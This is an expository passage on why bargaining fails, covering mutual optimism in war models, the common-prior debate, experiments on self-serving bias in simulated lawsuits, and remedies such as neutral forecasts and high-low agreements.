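Fey and Ramsay also point out that East knows its own strength exactly in that model, and argue that both sides must be uncertain before both can be optimistic. If West has even slight private information about its own strength, optimism and war no longer match exactly, because a weak East must then sometimes fight. This problem seems smaller than they suggest, because the probability that a weak East fights shrinks to zero along with West's private information. War without mutual optimism is therefore rare when that information is slight.

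In their most useful example, both sides face substantial uncertainty. Each state's strength is a random number between 0 and 1, known only to that state. The proposer makes a single offer. If war follows, it costs each side 0.1, and the proposer wins with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of the difference in strength (its own minus the other state's), so the probability ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. Their formula for the equilibrium implies that war breaks out for about 75 per cent of all pairs of strengths. The following table compares three definitions of mutual optimism.

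| Definition of mutual optimism | Share of pairs that meet it | Do those pairs always fight? |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 | 50% | No |
| Each side thinks it will probably win | 25% | Yes |
| No settlement would satisfy both sides' estimates | 2% | Yes |

The first row corresponds to a positive belief gap, and the last to an empty contract zone. Only 2 per cent of pairs have an empty contract zone, yet three quarters of all pairs go to war. Most of these wars happen because strong proposers make high demands to avoid looking weak, and their opponents often refuse. Fey and Ramsay prove that in a broad class of such models, an empty contract zone cannot be both necessary and sufficient for war, provided that states draw plausible conclusions from unexpected offers.

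Two states with a common prior can both be optimistic before they start talking, because neither knows what the other knows. But the no-bet results imply that they cannot both stay optimistic once everything relevant to their estimates is common knowledge. The plaintiff and the defendant in the lawsuit know each other's estimates and still disagree, so they must have different priors.

### Dropping the common prior

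*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, models states that start from different priors and may go to war as a result. It belongs to a tradition going back to Donald Wittman, who argued in 1979 that wars continue until the two sides' estimates are close enough for a settlement, with the fighting providing evidence that talks could not.

A simple illustration uses the counting rule from Yildiz's model of waiting to persuade. East starts as if it had seen ten battles and won seven of them, and West starts as if East had won four of the ten. Their estimates of East's chance are 0.7 and 0.4. After t further battles the gap is 3/(10 + t), whoever wins them. If the gap needs to fall to 0.2 before a settlement is possible, they have to fight five battles. (This treats the prize as a single future battle and ignores the value of waiting for the other side to learn.)

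The argument from the dice game does not apply here, because East can put West's readiness to fight down to West's prior.

Fey and Ramsay criticised this approach in a comment in 2006, and Smith and Stam defended their use of divergent beliefs in a reply the same year. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay accept that different priors can produce war even under their own three conditions. They object that such a model doesn't explain where the difference came from, because the leaders start with different beliefs for reasons unrelated to what they have learned or how they have reasoned.

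Fey and Ramsay also prove a result that weakens this objection. Any finite game in which leaders share a prior but make mistakes in processing information is equivalent to one in which fully rational leaders have different priors, and vice versa. They prefer to model the mistakes, because this shows what went wrong, but they call the choice largely a matter of taste. A model with different priors can therefore serve as shorthand for mistakes that nobody has yet identified, such as East's triple counting of its winning situation.

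### The case for and against common priors

Aumann defended the common prior assumption by arguing that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. If two people know exactly the same things, any reason one has for an estimate is also available to the other. Defenders of the assumption add that shared experience should bring people's beliefs together over time, and that without a common prior economists could explain any behaviour by choosing convenient priors. Hellman quotes Larry Samuelson's version of this last argument, that different priors are "capable of generating virtually any outcome".

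Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality does not require a common prior. The usual axioms of rational choice govern how a person's beliefs fit together and change with evidence, but not which beliefs the person should start with. Aumann's view depends on the further principle that there is one correct starting point for everyone. Robin Hanson has argued that rational agents with different priors must also disagree about how those priors came about.

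Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998. There was usually no earlier time at which the parties knew nothing and shared a set of probabilities. They have only their present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other, so it is unclear what it means to say that those beliefs came from a common prior. The no-bet result answers this using only present beliefs. The parties' beliefs are consistent with a common prior if there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that both would want to make it. But on this definition, the assumption is a substantial claim about what people believe now, which may be false.

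Yildiz's work bears on the other two arguments. His result with Acemoglu and Chernozhukov counts against the claim that shared experience must bring beliefs together. His theorem on immediate agreement gives the same prediction for a wide range of different priors, so dropping the common prior does not allow just any outcome. But the predictions depend on assumptions about how beliefs change, which is hard to observe, so the worry about convenient assumptions partly remains.

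### Priors that nearly coincide

Hellman gives another reply to the claim that anything can happen without a common prior. He measures how far apart the priors are and shows that small differences allow only small disagreements.

Present beliefs are usually consistent with many possible priors, so the distance ε is defined using the pair of priors, one for each party, that are closest together. It is the largest difference between the probabilities these two priors assign to any one event. If neither side can win or lose more than 1 on a bet, it cannot be common knowledge that each side expects to gain more than ε.

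This applies to a bet of 1 on the verdict. A plaintiff who puts its chance of winning at p expects to gain p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is more than ε if p is above (1 + ε)/2. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at q expects to gain 1 − 2q, which is more than ε if q is below (1 − ε)/2. It therefore cannot be common knowledge that both parties expect to gain more than ε. When ε is 0.1, it cannot be common knowledge that the plaintiff's estimate is above 0.55 and the defendant's is below 0.45.

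A related result is that if both estimates are common knowledge, they cannot differ by more than ε, whatever their values. Suppose ε is 0.1 in the lawsuit over 100,000 dollars, where a trial costs 20,000 in total. Risk-neutral parties whose estimates are common knowledge then always have a contract zone at least 10,000 dollars wide. If the original parties' estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 are common knowledge, their priors must be at least 0.3 apart.

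Small differences can still matter when the stakes are large, because the gain both sides expect from a bet grows with its size. Hellman notes that if ε is below one in a billion, the parties may have to risk billions of dollars for each to expect a gain of more than a few pennies. With ε at 0.1, they would need to risk far less, and if the costs of a trial stayed at 20,000 dollars, they could reach an impasse over any claim above 200,000 dollars.

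Parties who started with different priors may come to hold beliefs that fit a common one. In Hellman's example there are eight situations. One player's prior favours the last two and the other's favours the last four. Each then learns which group of situations contains the true one and considers every situation in that group equally likely. These are the beliefs they would hold if both had started by treating all eight as equally likely, so no bet can tempt them both in the way the no-bet result describes. Hellman also shows that the distance from a common prior cannot grow as the parties learn more, and that it reaches zero after a limited number of steps, though in a lawsuit the last step may be the verdict.

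## Experiments that assign people to opposite sides

The models explain what follows when a plaintiff and a defendant hold different beliefs, but not how they came to hold them. Court records are little help, because plaintiffs may be optimistic because they are plaintiffs, or may have sued because they were optimistic. Spamann (2024) notes the same problem with lawyers, whose forecasts lean towards the side they represent, but who also choose which side to work for. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning people to the two sides at random.

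In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer assigned people to opposite sides of a dispute in a series of experiments that all used the same road accident.

### The motorcycle case

In one experiment, one student played a motorcyclist suing for 100,000 dollars after a collision, and another played the car driver being sued. The experimenters took the case from a real lawsuit in Texas and cut it down to 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Both students read the same material, and each knew that the other had read it.

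The experimenters also gave the file to a judge in Texas, who decided what the motorcyclist should receive. According to Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, they didn't use the award from the original lawsuit because participants might have suspected them of picking the case for its outcome. The judge awarded $30,560, which participants did not learn until the end of the session.

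Before negotiating, each participant guessed what the judge had awarded and said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within 5,000 dollars of the award earned a bonus of one real dollar. The experimenters told participants that the other side would not see their answers, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, divided into six rounds. They talked face to face, and at the end of each round both submitted a sealed figure. If the driver offered at least as much as the motorcyclist asked, they settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid 5,000 dollars in legal fees and they tried again. If the sixth round also failed, the judge's award took effect, and each side had paid 25,000 dollars in fees.

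In the experiment described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the driver began with ten real dollars, each representing $10,000 in the case. A pair that settled for $40,000 in the first round ended with $6 for the driver and $4 for the motorcyclist. A pair that never settled lost half the money to fees, leaving $4.44 for the driver and $0.56 for the motorcyclist.

Since both sides held identical files, neither had private information about the case. The file was deliberately long and ambiguous. Landeo argues that a bias tied to a role may not appear in the games economists usually run, where "player A" and "player B" divide a sum without any context.

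### The size of the bias and the chance of a deal

In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) used the case to test Priest and Klein's model, in which neither side's errors favour that side on average. Under this model, defendants should forecast a higher award than plaintiffs do about as often as they forecast a lower one.

The undergraduates and law students who took part made forecasts of the award that favoured their own side, and their ideas of a fair settlement were biased in the same way. The size of this bias strongly predicted failure to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), which reviews the whole series of experiments, reports that the plaintiffs' average forecast was almost twice the defendants'.

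*Creating Convergence* also reports another run of the basic design, in which MBA students at Chicago and Pennsylvania played for points towards a course grade. About half the pairs received a treatment meant to reduce the bias. Among the 26 pairs that did not, plaintiffs' forecasts averaged $21,783 above defendants', and nine pairs never settled. The average pair spent $27,308 on fees, more than a quarter of the claim.

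Across the treated and untreated pairs, 39 settled and ten did not. The two sides' forecasts differed by an average of $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in the pairs that did not.

This is a strong association, but it doesn't show that the forecasts caused the failures. Some people may be combative, and would both think highly of their own case and refuse to compromise. They would fail to settle even if someone corrected their forecasts. The experimenters randomly assigned who was plaintiff and who was defendant, but not how biased each participant became.

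### Learning the role after reading the file

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, therefore randomly varied when pairs learned their roles. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file, answered the two questions and negotiated. The others read the file and answered the questions first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. Everything else was the same for both groups.

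When participants knew their role from the start, plaintiffs' forecasts and the settlements they considered fair were significantly higher than defendants'. These gaps were wider than among participants who learned their role late. Participants who knew their role from the start also took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

Combative people should have been about equally common in both groups, so they cannot explain the difference. Incentives cannot explain it either, since once the talks began every plaintiff wanted a high settlement and every defendant a low one. If incentives alone distorted judgement, the late group's judgement should have become as distorted as the early group's as soon as they learned their roles. The experimenters had expected the timing to matter because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

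The important finding is the difference in settlement between the groups. The difference in belief gaps is less informative than it looks, because the late group answered the questions before they had a side. Their answers could not favor that side, so the design guaranteed a narrower gap.

It is also hard to tell which part of the procedure helped the late group. Before they had a side, they both read the file and wrote down a neutral estimate, and they may have felt bound by that estimate. A third group that read the file before having a side but wrote no estimate would have separated the two effects.

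Autor points out that the timing no longer seems to affect whether a pair settled once one accounts for how differently its two members saw the case. One would expect this if the timing worked by changing people's beliefs. But only the timing was randomly assigned, so the comparison between pairs with similar beliefs is again a correlation. A combative temperament could affect both how differently the members saw the case and whether they settled.

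### Selective reading

After the talks, participants rated 16 arguments from the case from 0 to 10 for how much weight they thought a judge would give each one. Eight arguments favoured the plaintiff and eight the defendant. Each side gave relatively more weight to the arguments that favoured it, and the difference was larger among participants who had known their role while reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively.

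On their own, these ratings are weak evidence of how people interpreted the file. Participants gave them after spending up to half an hour making the same arguments to an opponent, and people can come to believe a position by arguing for it.

Experiments with other cases support the same conclusion. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people negotiated over pay under the threat of a strike that was costly to both sides. The more the negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own sides, the longer the strikes lasted. The negotiators also remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side.

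In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014), participants acted as prosecutor or defence counsel in a criminal case and then predicted the court's ruling. Their predictions favoured their assigned side even though the role had ended and they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. Telling them that the prediction was in preparation for a plea bargain, where accuracy would be most useful, did not reduce this bias.

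Engel and Glöckner explain this by a tendency towards coherence. People find mixed evidence uncomfortable, so as they move towards a conclusion they adjust their view of each piece until it fits. Their participants mainly played down evidence that pointed the other way. In an earlier study that they describe, Dan Simon and colleagues found the same adjustment both when people reached their own verdicts and when they predicted what somebody else would decide.

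The evidence suggests that participants believed their forecasts and were not posturing. In the accident case, the forecasts were private and participants earned money for accurate ones. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* compares what people say in public with what they say in private and finds the two consistent, which suggests that people believe their own biased assessments. Sincere belief makes settlement harder, because a plaintiff who expects a large award will refuse a reasonable offer even in the last round, when one who was only bluffing would accept it.

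The experiments also bear on the dispute over common priors. Two strangers drawn from the same group of students and reading the same pages should, on average, start from the same beliefs, and their assigned role gives them no information about the accident. The role either works like a different prior or causes a mistake in processing the evidence. Fey and Ramsay proved that these two descriptions are equivalent in finite games, but the experiments support the second as an account of what happened, because the difference in beliefs appeared while people read and depended on when they learned their side.

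### A smaller effect in the replication

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading the file again settled less often than pairs who learned them afterwards. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to a null model, in which the timing makes no difference.

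These two statements can be reconciled. An analysis of this kind typically compares how well the new data fit an effect of the original size with how well they fit no effect at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an original study found a difference of 20 percentage points and a replication finds 5, with a standard error of 7. The new result is nearly eight times as likely if there is no effect as if the effect is 20 points, but the best estimate from the replication is still 5 points. Small effects often produce results like this.

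Hippel and Hoeppner describe their results as largely consistent with the original ones, and attribute the support for the null model to the much smaller effect they saw in a tightly controlled laboratory. The setting may have reduced the effect, since face-to-face talks may well give a biased party more opportunity to hold firm. But first studies also tend to overstate effects because striking results are more likely to be published, and one replication isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

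They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of the relationship between knowing one's role early and failing to settle. This supports the original account of the mechanism, but it has the same weakness as before, because the weights were not randomly assigned.

The direction of the 1995 result is therefore fairly credible, but its size is not, so it would be unsafe to assume that learning one's side before reading the evidence makes a large difference to the chance of a deal. Broader evidence, including results from the MBA students of 1997 and the students who played siblings for Andreoni and Madoff, supports the belief gap between people who know their side from the start.

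### Forecasts or fairness

Each participant in the accident case forecasts the verdict and judges what would be fair, and both answers tend to favour the participant's own side. If the forecasts cause the impasse, the inequality from the lawsuit should fit the results, but if the judgements of fairness cause it, people should also refuse deals they expect to be better than the verdict.

A pair that settles in the first round avoids all 50,000 dollars of their combined fees. Each failed round reduces that saving by 10,000 dollars. By the last round the parties have paid all the fees, so a settlement saves them no fees.

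| Round | Fees a deal would still save, both sides together | Average untreated pair (gap 21,783) | Average failed pair (gap 41,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | can settle | can settle |
| 2 | 40,000 | can settle | no contract zone |
| 3 | 30,000 | can settle | no contract zone |
| 4 | 20,000 | no contract zone | no contract zone |
| 5 | 10,000 | no contract zone | no contract zone |
| 6 | 0 | no contract zone | no contract zone |

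The table treats each forecast as the award that the participant expects on average, and assumes risk neutrality. The average failed pair could have settled in the first round but not later, although neither side's forecast changed, because fees give the parties a reason to settle only until they have been paid. A pair that spends the first few rounds testing each other can therefore lose its contract zone.

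Differences in forecasts could account for many of the failures, but they don't explain why a pair would let the early rounds pass without settling. Since the offers were sealed and simultaneous, some pairs with room for a deal may have failed to settle by asking for slightly too much. Others may have held out for a better share, or thought a deal unfair even though it beat the verdict.

The forecasts are also a crude measure of what each side thought the claim was worth. Participants earned the bonus if their forecast was within 5,000 dollars of the award, so their best answer was the most likely figure, which can be far from the average. A plaintiff who saw a 60 per cent chance of about 30,000 dollars and a 40 per cent chance of about 90,000 should have forecast 30,000, although the average award they expected was about 54,000.

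Loewenstein and colleagues concluded in 1993 that disputants seemed to care more about reaching a settlement they considered fair than about maximising their expected money. People's judgments of fairness can be biased even when they aren't forecasting anything. *Creating Convergence* describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis (1979), who told people that one worker had put in seven hours for 25 dollars and another had put in ten, and asked what the second should receive. The average answer was 35.24 dollars when people imagined themselves as the second worker and 30.29 dollars when they imagined the other person in that role.

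People in that experiment differed over which principle to apply, although they all knew the hours and had no judge's decision to predict. Equal pay would give 25 dollars, and an equal hourly rate would give 35.71 dollars. People leaned towards the hourly rate more strongly when it benefited them.

Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, asks when a disagreement of this kind is enough to stop a deal. In her model, people dislike ending up further behind the other party than they think fair. Suppose Ann can make Bob one offer on how to split a dollar. If he refuses, she gets $0.40 and he gets $0.10, and both know this. Ann thinks a fair split is proportional to those fallbacks, with $0.80 for her and $0.20 for him. Bob thinks an equal split is fair, and he counts each cent by which he unfairly trails Ann as a cent lost.

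If Bob refuses, he has 0.10 and trails Ann by 0.30, so he values refusal at minus 0.20. He will accept an offer of 0.27, which leaves him about as well off by this measure, but nothing less. If Ann knows this, she offers 0.27 and keeps 0.73, far more than her fallback, so they make a deal even though they disagree about what is fair.

Now suppose that Ann doesn't realise her view is partial and assumes that Bob shares it. Someone who thought 0.80 to 0.20 was fair would accept as little as 0.17, so she offers Bob 0.17. He refuses, and they end with 0.50 between them. He would also have refused 0.20, which Ann would consider fair. Kohnz concludes that in this setting bias alone never makes talks break down; the proposer must also be unaware of it.

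An earlier result from the accident case suggests that this is not the full explanation. Babcock and colleagues report that telling disputants about the bias changed neither its size nor the chance of settlement. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

In Kohnz's model, recognizing the other side's bias but not one's own would be enough for a deal, because Ann only needs to know what Bob will refuse. It is not enough in the accident case, where a judge decides the award if the parties don't settle. A plaintiff who thinks the defendant is biased still expects a large award from the judge, and so has no reason to accept less. The failure of the warning therefore suggests that the parties' forecasts of the award cause some of the failures to settle.

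The two judgements probably can't be completely separated in this case, because people form both from the same reading of the same file. A cleaner test of fairness needs a case in which both sides already know what will happen if they don't reach a deal.

### Overconfidence when the fallback is known

In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) report such an experiment, run at the University of Lausanne. Both members of a pair knew they would get nothing if they failed to agree, so there was no verdict to be optimistic about. Any division that gave each side something was better than no deal.

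The 190 participants, most of them undergraduates, first took a 46-question general knowledge quiz. Half got an easy quiz and half a hard one, at random. People tend to think they have done better than others on an easy quiz and worse on a hard one, because they forget that the others found it just as easy or hard.

The experimenters then put people into pairs at random. Pairs that had ranked well on average had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and pairs that had ranked badly had 20. Participants estimated their own rank and their partner's, learned which of the two had done better, and said what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Each pair had ten minutes to agree by exchanging proposals over a computer network.

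After the easy quiz, 15 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent after the hard one. Participants who had taken the easy quiz also disagreed more about what each deserved. After the easy quiz, 28 per cent of pairs with the small sum failed to agree and got nothing. Every pair with the large sum agreed, and most divided it equally.

The pairs with the small sum opened with fairly close proposals but made few concessions, while the overconfident pairs with the large sum opened further apart and then made concessions. One plausible reason is that a small sum suggests the pair did poorly on the quiz. Someone who feels sure that they did well may blame their partner and see no reason to concede.

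The percentages correspond to seven failures in 47 pairs after the easy quiz and two in 48 after the hard one. If the quiz made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9 per cent of the time. The contrast between the small and the large sum is weaker evidence of cause, because the sums were not randomly assigned. Pairs with the small sum had performed worse and may have differed in other ways.

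Together with the accident case, the Lausanne result makes it likely that a belief about what one deserves can prevent a deal even when the parties agree about the fallback. It doesn't show how often this happens when there is a real verdict to forecast. The simple inequality would have predicted no failures in Lausanne, so a contract zone calculated from forecasts alone will probably overstate how many disputes can settle.

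### Students, one case and one attempt

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, and most of the evidence linking the bias to impasse comes from the same 27-page case file about a traffic accident. The bias has also appeared in simulated strikes, criminal trials and family disputes, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to that case. But the experimenters chose this file because it was unclear, and a clearer one would presumably produce a smaller gap.

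Each pair also played only once, so nobody could reconsider after a verdict and negotiate again, as insurers and trial lawyers do for years. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would cure the bias, because litigants would find it easier to blame unfair judges and would have to lose many cases before they questioned their own judgement. They also cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate schoolteachers' contracts share the bias.

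Spamann, following Eigen and Listokin, distinguishes parties to a dispute from their advocates. The students were parties, playing for their own money or grades, whereas a lawyer argues for a client's interests. It is not obvious which role should distort judgement more. Real litigants may also care about precedent or reputation, motives that the accident case left out.

The stakes were a few dollars or some course credit. As Babcock and colleagues acknowledge, participants may also have picked up cues about how the experimenters expected them to behave. A student told to play "the plaintiff" may act like one. Engel and Glöckner paid participants for accuracy after the role had ended, which makes play-acting a less likely explanation of the forecasts but provides little evidence about how stubbornly people negotiate while the role lasts.

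Because both sides had the same file, the accident case shows that private information is not necessary for impasse, but not how much it contributes when it is present. Sean Sullivan's *Why Wait to Settle?* (2016) tests in the laboratory whether private information explains why litigants delay settling. Landeo's review covers two earlier experiments in which one side knew more than the other. Their results supported the standard predictions, but also pointed to concerns about fairness and errors of judgement that the standard models leave out. Comparing the two causes fairly would require an experiment that varies both, with some pairs learning their roles late and some plaintiffs holding pages that the defendant has never seen.

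## Ways to restore agreement, and how they were tested

When the parties' beliefs are too far apart for any fixed settlement, a court or mediator can try to narrow the gap. Several experiments test ways of doing this. The parties can also go on disagreeing and sign a deal whose terms depend on who turns out to be right. The evidence on such deals comes mostly from theory and from one insurer's files.

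### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In the accident case, people who learned their side only after reading the file were less biased. A court can't use this method, because a real motorcyclist knows his side from the moment of the crash. Babcock and colleagues therefore looked for a method that would work on people who already knew their side.

A 1997 experiment tested a written exercise on 49 pairs of MBA students. After reading the case file, the students in 23 pairs also read a short paragraph explaining that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so the judge's award is often worse than they expect. They were then asked to list the weaknesses in their own case. The other 26 pairs went straight from the case file to the usual questions and the negotiation.

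| | No list (26 pairs) | List of weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that never settled | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's forecast minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average rounds to settle (no deal counted as 7) | 4.08 | 2.39 |

The percentages in the first row represent nine pairs and one pair. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, but with so few failures the true size of the effect is uncertain. The size of the remaining belief gap is also uncertain, since its standard error is about $6,100.

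The list removed the bias in the forecasts but did not narrow the wide gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's forecasts in each pair. The defendant's forecast was now the higher one about as often as the plaintiff's, which is the kind of error Priest and Klein's model assumes.

Among students who wrote a list, the size of the gap between forecasts had no visible relationship with the time it took to settle, although the inequality predicts trouble when the plaintiff's forecast is much higher than the defendant's. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the exercise also reduced the effect of a given disagreement. Perhaps people who have just written down what is wrong with their case hold their forecast less firmly, or feel less entitled to a large sum. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

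It also can't show whether the effect came from writing the list. Plaintiffs read in the paragraph that awards tend to be lower than they expect, and defendants read that awards tend to be higher, so a student could have improved the forecast just by following the hint. A group that read the paragraph but wrote nothing would have separated the two effects.

People applied the earlier warning about the bias only to their opponents, which makes it less likely that information alone explains the result. Babcock and colleagues also cite research on other errors of judgement in which warnings failed and listing counterarguments helped. For example, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that people became less overconfident about a prediction after listing reasons why it might be wrong.

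Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, which quotes Loewenstein on these exercises, reports that having people write an essay on the other side's point of view did not work, and that having them list the holes in their own case "helped a bit". The table suggests a much larger effect from listing the holes.

Babcock and colleagues proposed that judges use the exercise in pretrial conferences, or that courts add it to compulsory mediation. The exercise costs little, and nobody gains by falsifying the list because neither the opponent nor the judge sees it. But they acknowledged that real disputes involve complications missing from their experiment, including lawyers whose interests differ from their clients'. Such differences turned out to matter in a Mexico City trial of a different remedy.

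### A neutral forecast

A neutral evaluator tells both sides what a court would probably do. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) tested a statistical version of this in live cases at Mexico City's labour court, where dismissed workers sue for severance pay. In the first phase, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 1.47 on average, a belief gap of 0.47.

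The researchers trained machine-learning models on concluded cases, about 5,000 of them in the later phases. They chose ongoing cases at random and gave the parties a sheet showing how cases like theirs usually ended and how much workers recovered. Someone from the research team spent about five minutes explaining it.

In the first phase, about 6 per cent of cases without a forecast settled on the day of the hearing, compared with about 11 per cent of cases with one. In the second phase, which was limited to first hearings, the settlement rate was about 4 percentage points higher with a forecast, from a base of 16 per cent, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance.

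When the worker attended the hearing, the forecast raised same-day settlement by about 13 percentage points in the pooled data from both phases, and the difference was still about 11 points after 42 months. When only the worker's lawyer was there to receive the forecast, it had no effect on settlement that day or later.

Sadka and colleagues infer that lawyers did not pass the forecast on. A private lawyer typically takes 30 per cent of whatever the worker recovers, and the median lawyer they surveyed had more than 30 cases under way. Such a lawyer can risk losing at trial and wait years for the result, while a worker who has just lost a job often can't. Workers chose whether to attend, so those who came may have differed from those who stayed away. But forecasts were assigned at random among those who came, so the effect on them is more certain than the explanation for why there was no effect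 when workers were absent.

The forecast increased settlement although it changed workers' beliefs only slightly. In a third phase, the researchers approached dismissed workers who had not yet sued. These workers put their chance of winning at 89 per cent on average, and seeing the forecast reduced this by only 6 points. In the earlier phases, the models had put the average worker's chance at 41 and 33 per cent. The forecast raised settlement within two months by about 6 points, from 39 per cent.

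The extra settlements in the first two phases came mainly from claims with modest predicted payments. This fits the inequality, because legal costs are a larger fraction of a small claim, so a small change in beliefs is more likely to create a contract zone. The sheet may also have worked by teaching people the law, since only 27 per cent of the workers surveyed knew how many days' pay they were legally entitled to.

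Most of the extra settlements seem to have helped the workers. Among cases that received a forecast, the share ending in a settlement was 6.5 percentage points higher, and the share ending in a judgment that awarded the worker nothing was 7.3 percentage points lower.

The researchers also gave some parties a leaflet saying that the court had free and impartial conciliators, but it had no effect on settlement. Babcock and colleagues describe a similar result in New Jersey, which required arbitration in car accident suits. Most cases that went to arbitration would have settled anyway, and settlement rates and costs changed little. These results suggest that a new forum achieves little if it doesn't change the parties' forecasts. They don't establish how well mediation works, which many other randomised studies have examined.

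### When more information widens the gap

Courts make litigants exchange documents, partly on the theory that people who have seen the same evidence will expect similar verdicts. Loewenstein and Moore (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, tested this theory in a bargaining experiment. Sharing information made the parties' expectations more similar when the information had only one obvious interpretation, but when it could be read in several ways, sharing it made their expectations diverge and delayed settlement.

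Both results follow from the updating rule used earlier. Suppose the supplier and the customer in the 100,000-dollar lawsuit both start with a 0.5 estimate that the supplier will win, so they can easily settle. Then they exchange an ambiguous email. The supplier thinks such an email is twice as common in cases that suppliers win, and the customer thinks it is twice as common in cases that suppliers lose. The supplier's estimate rises to 0.67, the customer's falls to 0.33, and they can no longer settle.

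Now suppose they start at 0.7 and 0.4 and find a signed delivery note, which both agree is nine times as common in cases that suppliers win. Their estimates rise to 0.95 and 0.86. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.1, which makes a settlement possible.

*When Ignorance Is Bliss* therefore points to a risk in forced disclosure. A rule that makes both sides hand over thousands of ambiguous pages may give each more material for its own version of events.

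### Betting on the verdict

The parties can also keep their different beliefs and make the payment depend on the event they disagree about. Suppose another supplier is suing the same customer over the same contract clause, and both parties expect the two cases to come out the same way. They agree to drop their own suit, and the customer will pay 100,000 dollars if the other supplier wins and nothing if it loses.

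The supplier thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so it values this deal at 70,000, compared with 60,000 for a trial. The customer puts the supplier's chance at 0.4, so it expects to pay 40,000 instead of 50,000. Each expects to be 10,000 better off, and each will be, whatever the court decides, because neither has to pay for a trial.

This deal satisfies both parties, which no fixed sum could have done, because it pays the supplier in the event the supplier thinks likely and the customer thinks unlikely. For every 10,000 dollars of difference between the two possible payments, the supplier expects to receive 3,000 dollars more than the customer expects to pay. A trial also offers this gain, but it costs 20,000 dollars.

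Few litigants have a test case, but some can make their own trial cheaper. If each side paid 2,000 dollars for a short hearing and expected it to produce the verdict it expected from a full trial, the supplier would expect to net 68,000 dollars after the fee, and the customer would expect to pay 42,000 in total. California and New York run shortened jury trials, and their rules let the parties agree to set limits on how much the defendant pays, whatever the verdict.

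### High-low agreements

In a high-low agreement, the defendant promises to pay at least a certain sum whatever the verdict, and the plaintiff promises to accept no more than a higher sum.

Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, describe a case from 2004 in which a truck hit a pickup from behind and injured its driver, Delbert Sanders. The defendants admitted liability but disputed how badly he was hurt. He demanded 1.3 million dollars and they offered 500,000. Before the verdict, the two sides agreed that the defendants would pay at least 300,000 and at most 1.5 million. The jury awarded 5.25 million, so the defendants paid 1.5 million.

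Prescott and colleagues explain such agreements as a mixture of betting and insurance. Mutually optimistic parties want to bet on the verdict, but if they are also risk averse, a full trial may be a larger bet than they want.

Suppose it is the morning of the trial. The supplier and the customer have already paid most of their legal costs, and the trial will cost each of them only another 2,000 dollars. Both are now very cautious, and each would give up 15,000 dollars to avoid the full gamble. A gamble half as large has a quarter of the variance, so each would give up 3,750 dollars to avoid it.

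| | Worth to the supplier | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with no agreement | 53,000 | 57,000 |
| Settlement at 55,000 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Trial with a low of 27,000 and a high of 77,000 | 56,250 | 52,750 |

Both parties prefer the high-low agreement to splitting the difference. It keeps half of the bet, which they value at 15,000 between them, and removes three quarters of the cost of the risk.

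Prescott and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a large American insurer's records of claims that closed between 2004 and 2009. They found 246 high-low agreements, with an average low of about 44,000 dollars and an average high of about 161,000 dollars. Almost 4 per cent of the claims that went to trial or arbitration had one. In those cases, the final payment fell between the two limits 68 per cent of the time, equalled the low 15 per cent of the time and equalled the high another 15 per cent. Most of the 246 claims with agreements never reached a verdict, because the parties later settled in full.

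The insurer and the claimants were more likely to discuss or sign high-low agreements when a trial would be cheap and its outcome hard to predict, as the model implies. But the records don't include the parties' forecasts or any measure of their risk aversion, and Prescott and colleagues say only that the patterns are consistent with their explanation. Parties who agreed about the odds might also sign a high-low agreement if they could not agree on a settlement amount and feared an extreme verdict.

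Companies use similar contracts in mergers. When the bank First Union bid for BancFlorida in 1994, it offered 0.669 of a share for each BancFlorida share as long as First Union's stock price stayed within a narrow range. Outside that range, BancFlorida's shareholders would receive stock worth 28 or 30 dollars for each share. The two sides could therefore sign the deal even if they disagreed about where First Union's stock price was going.

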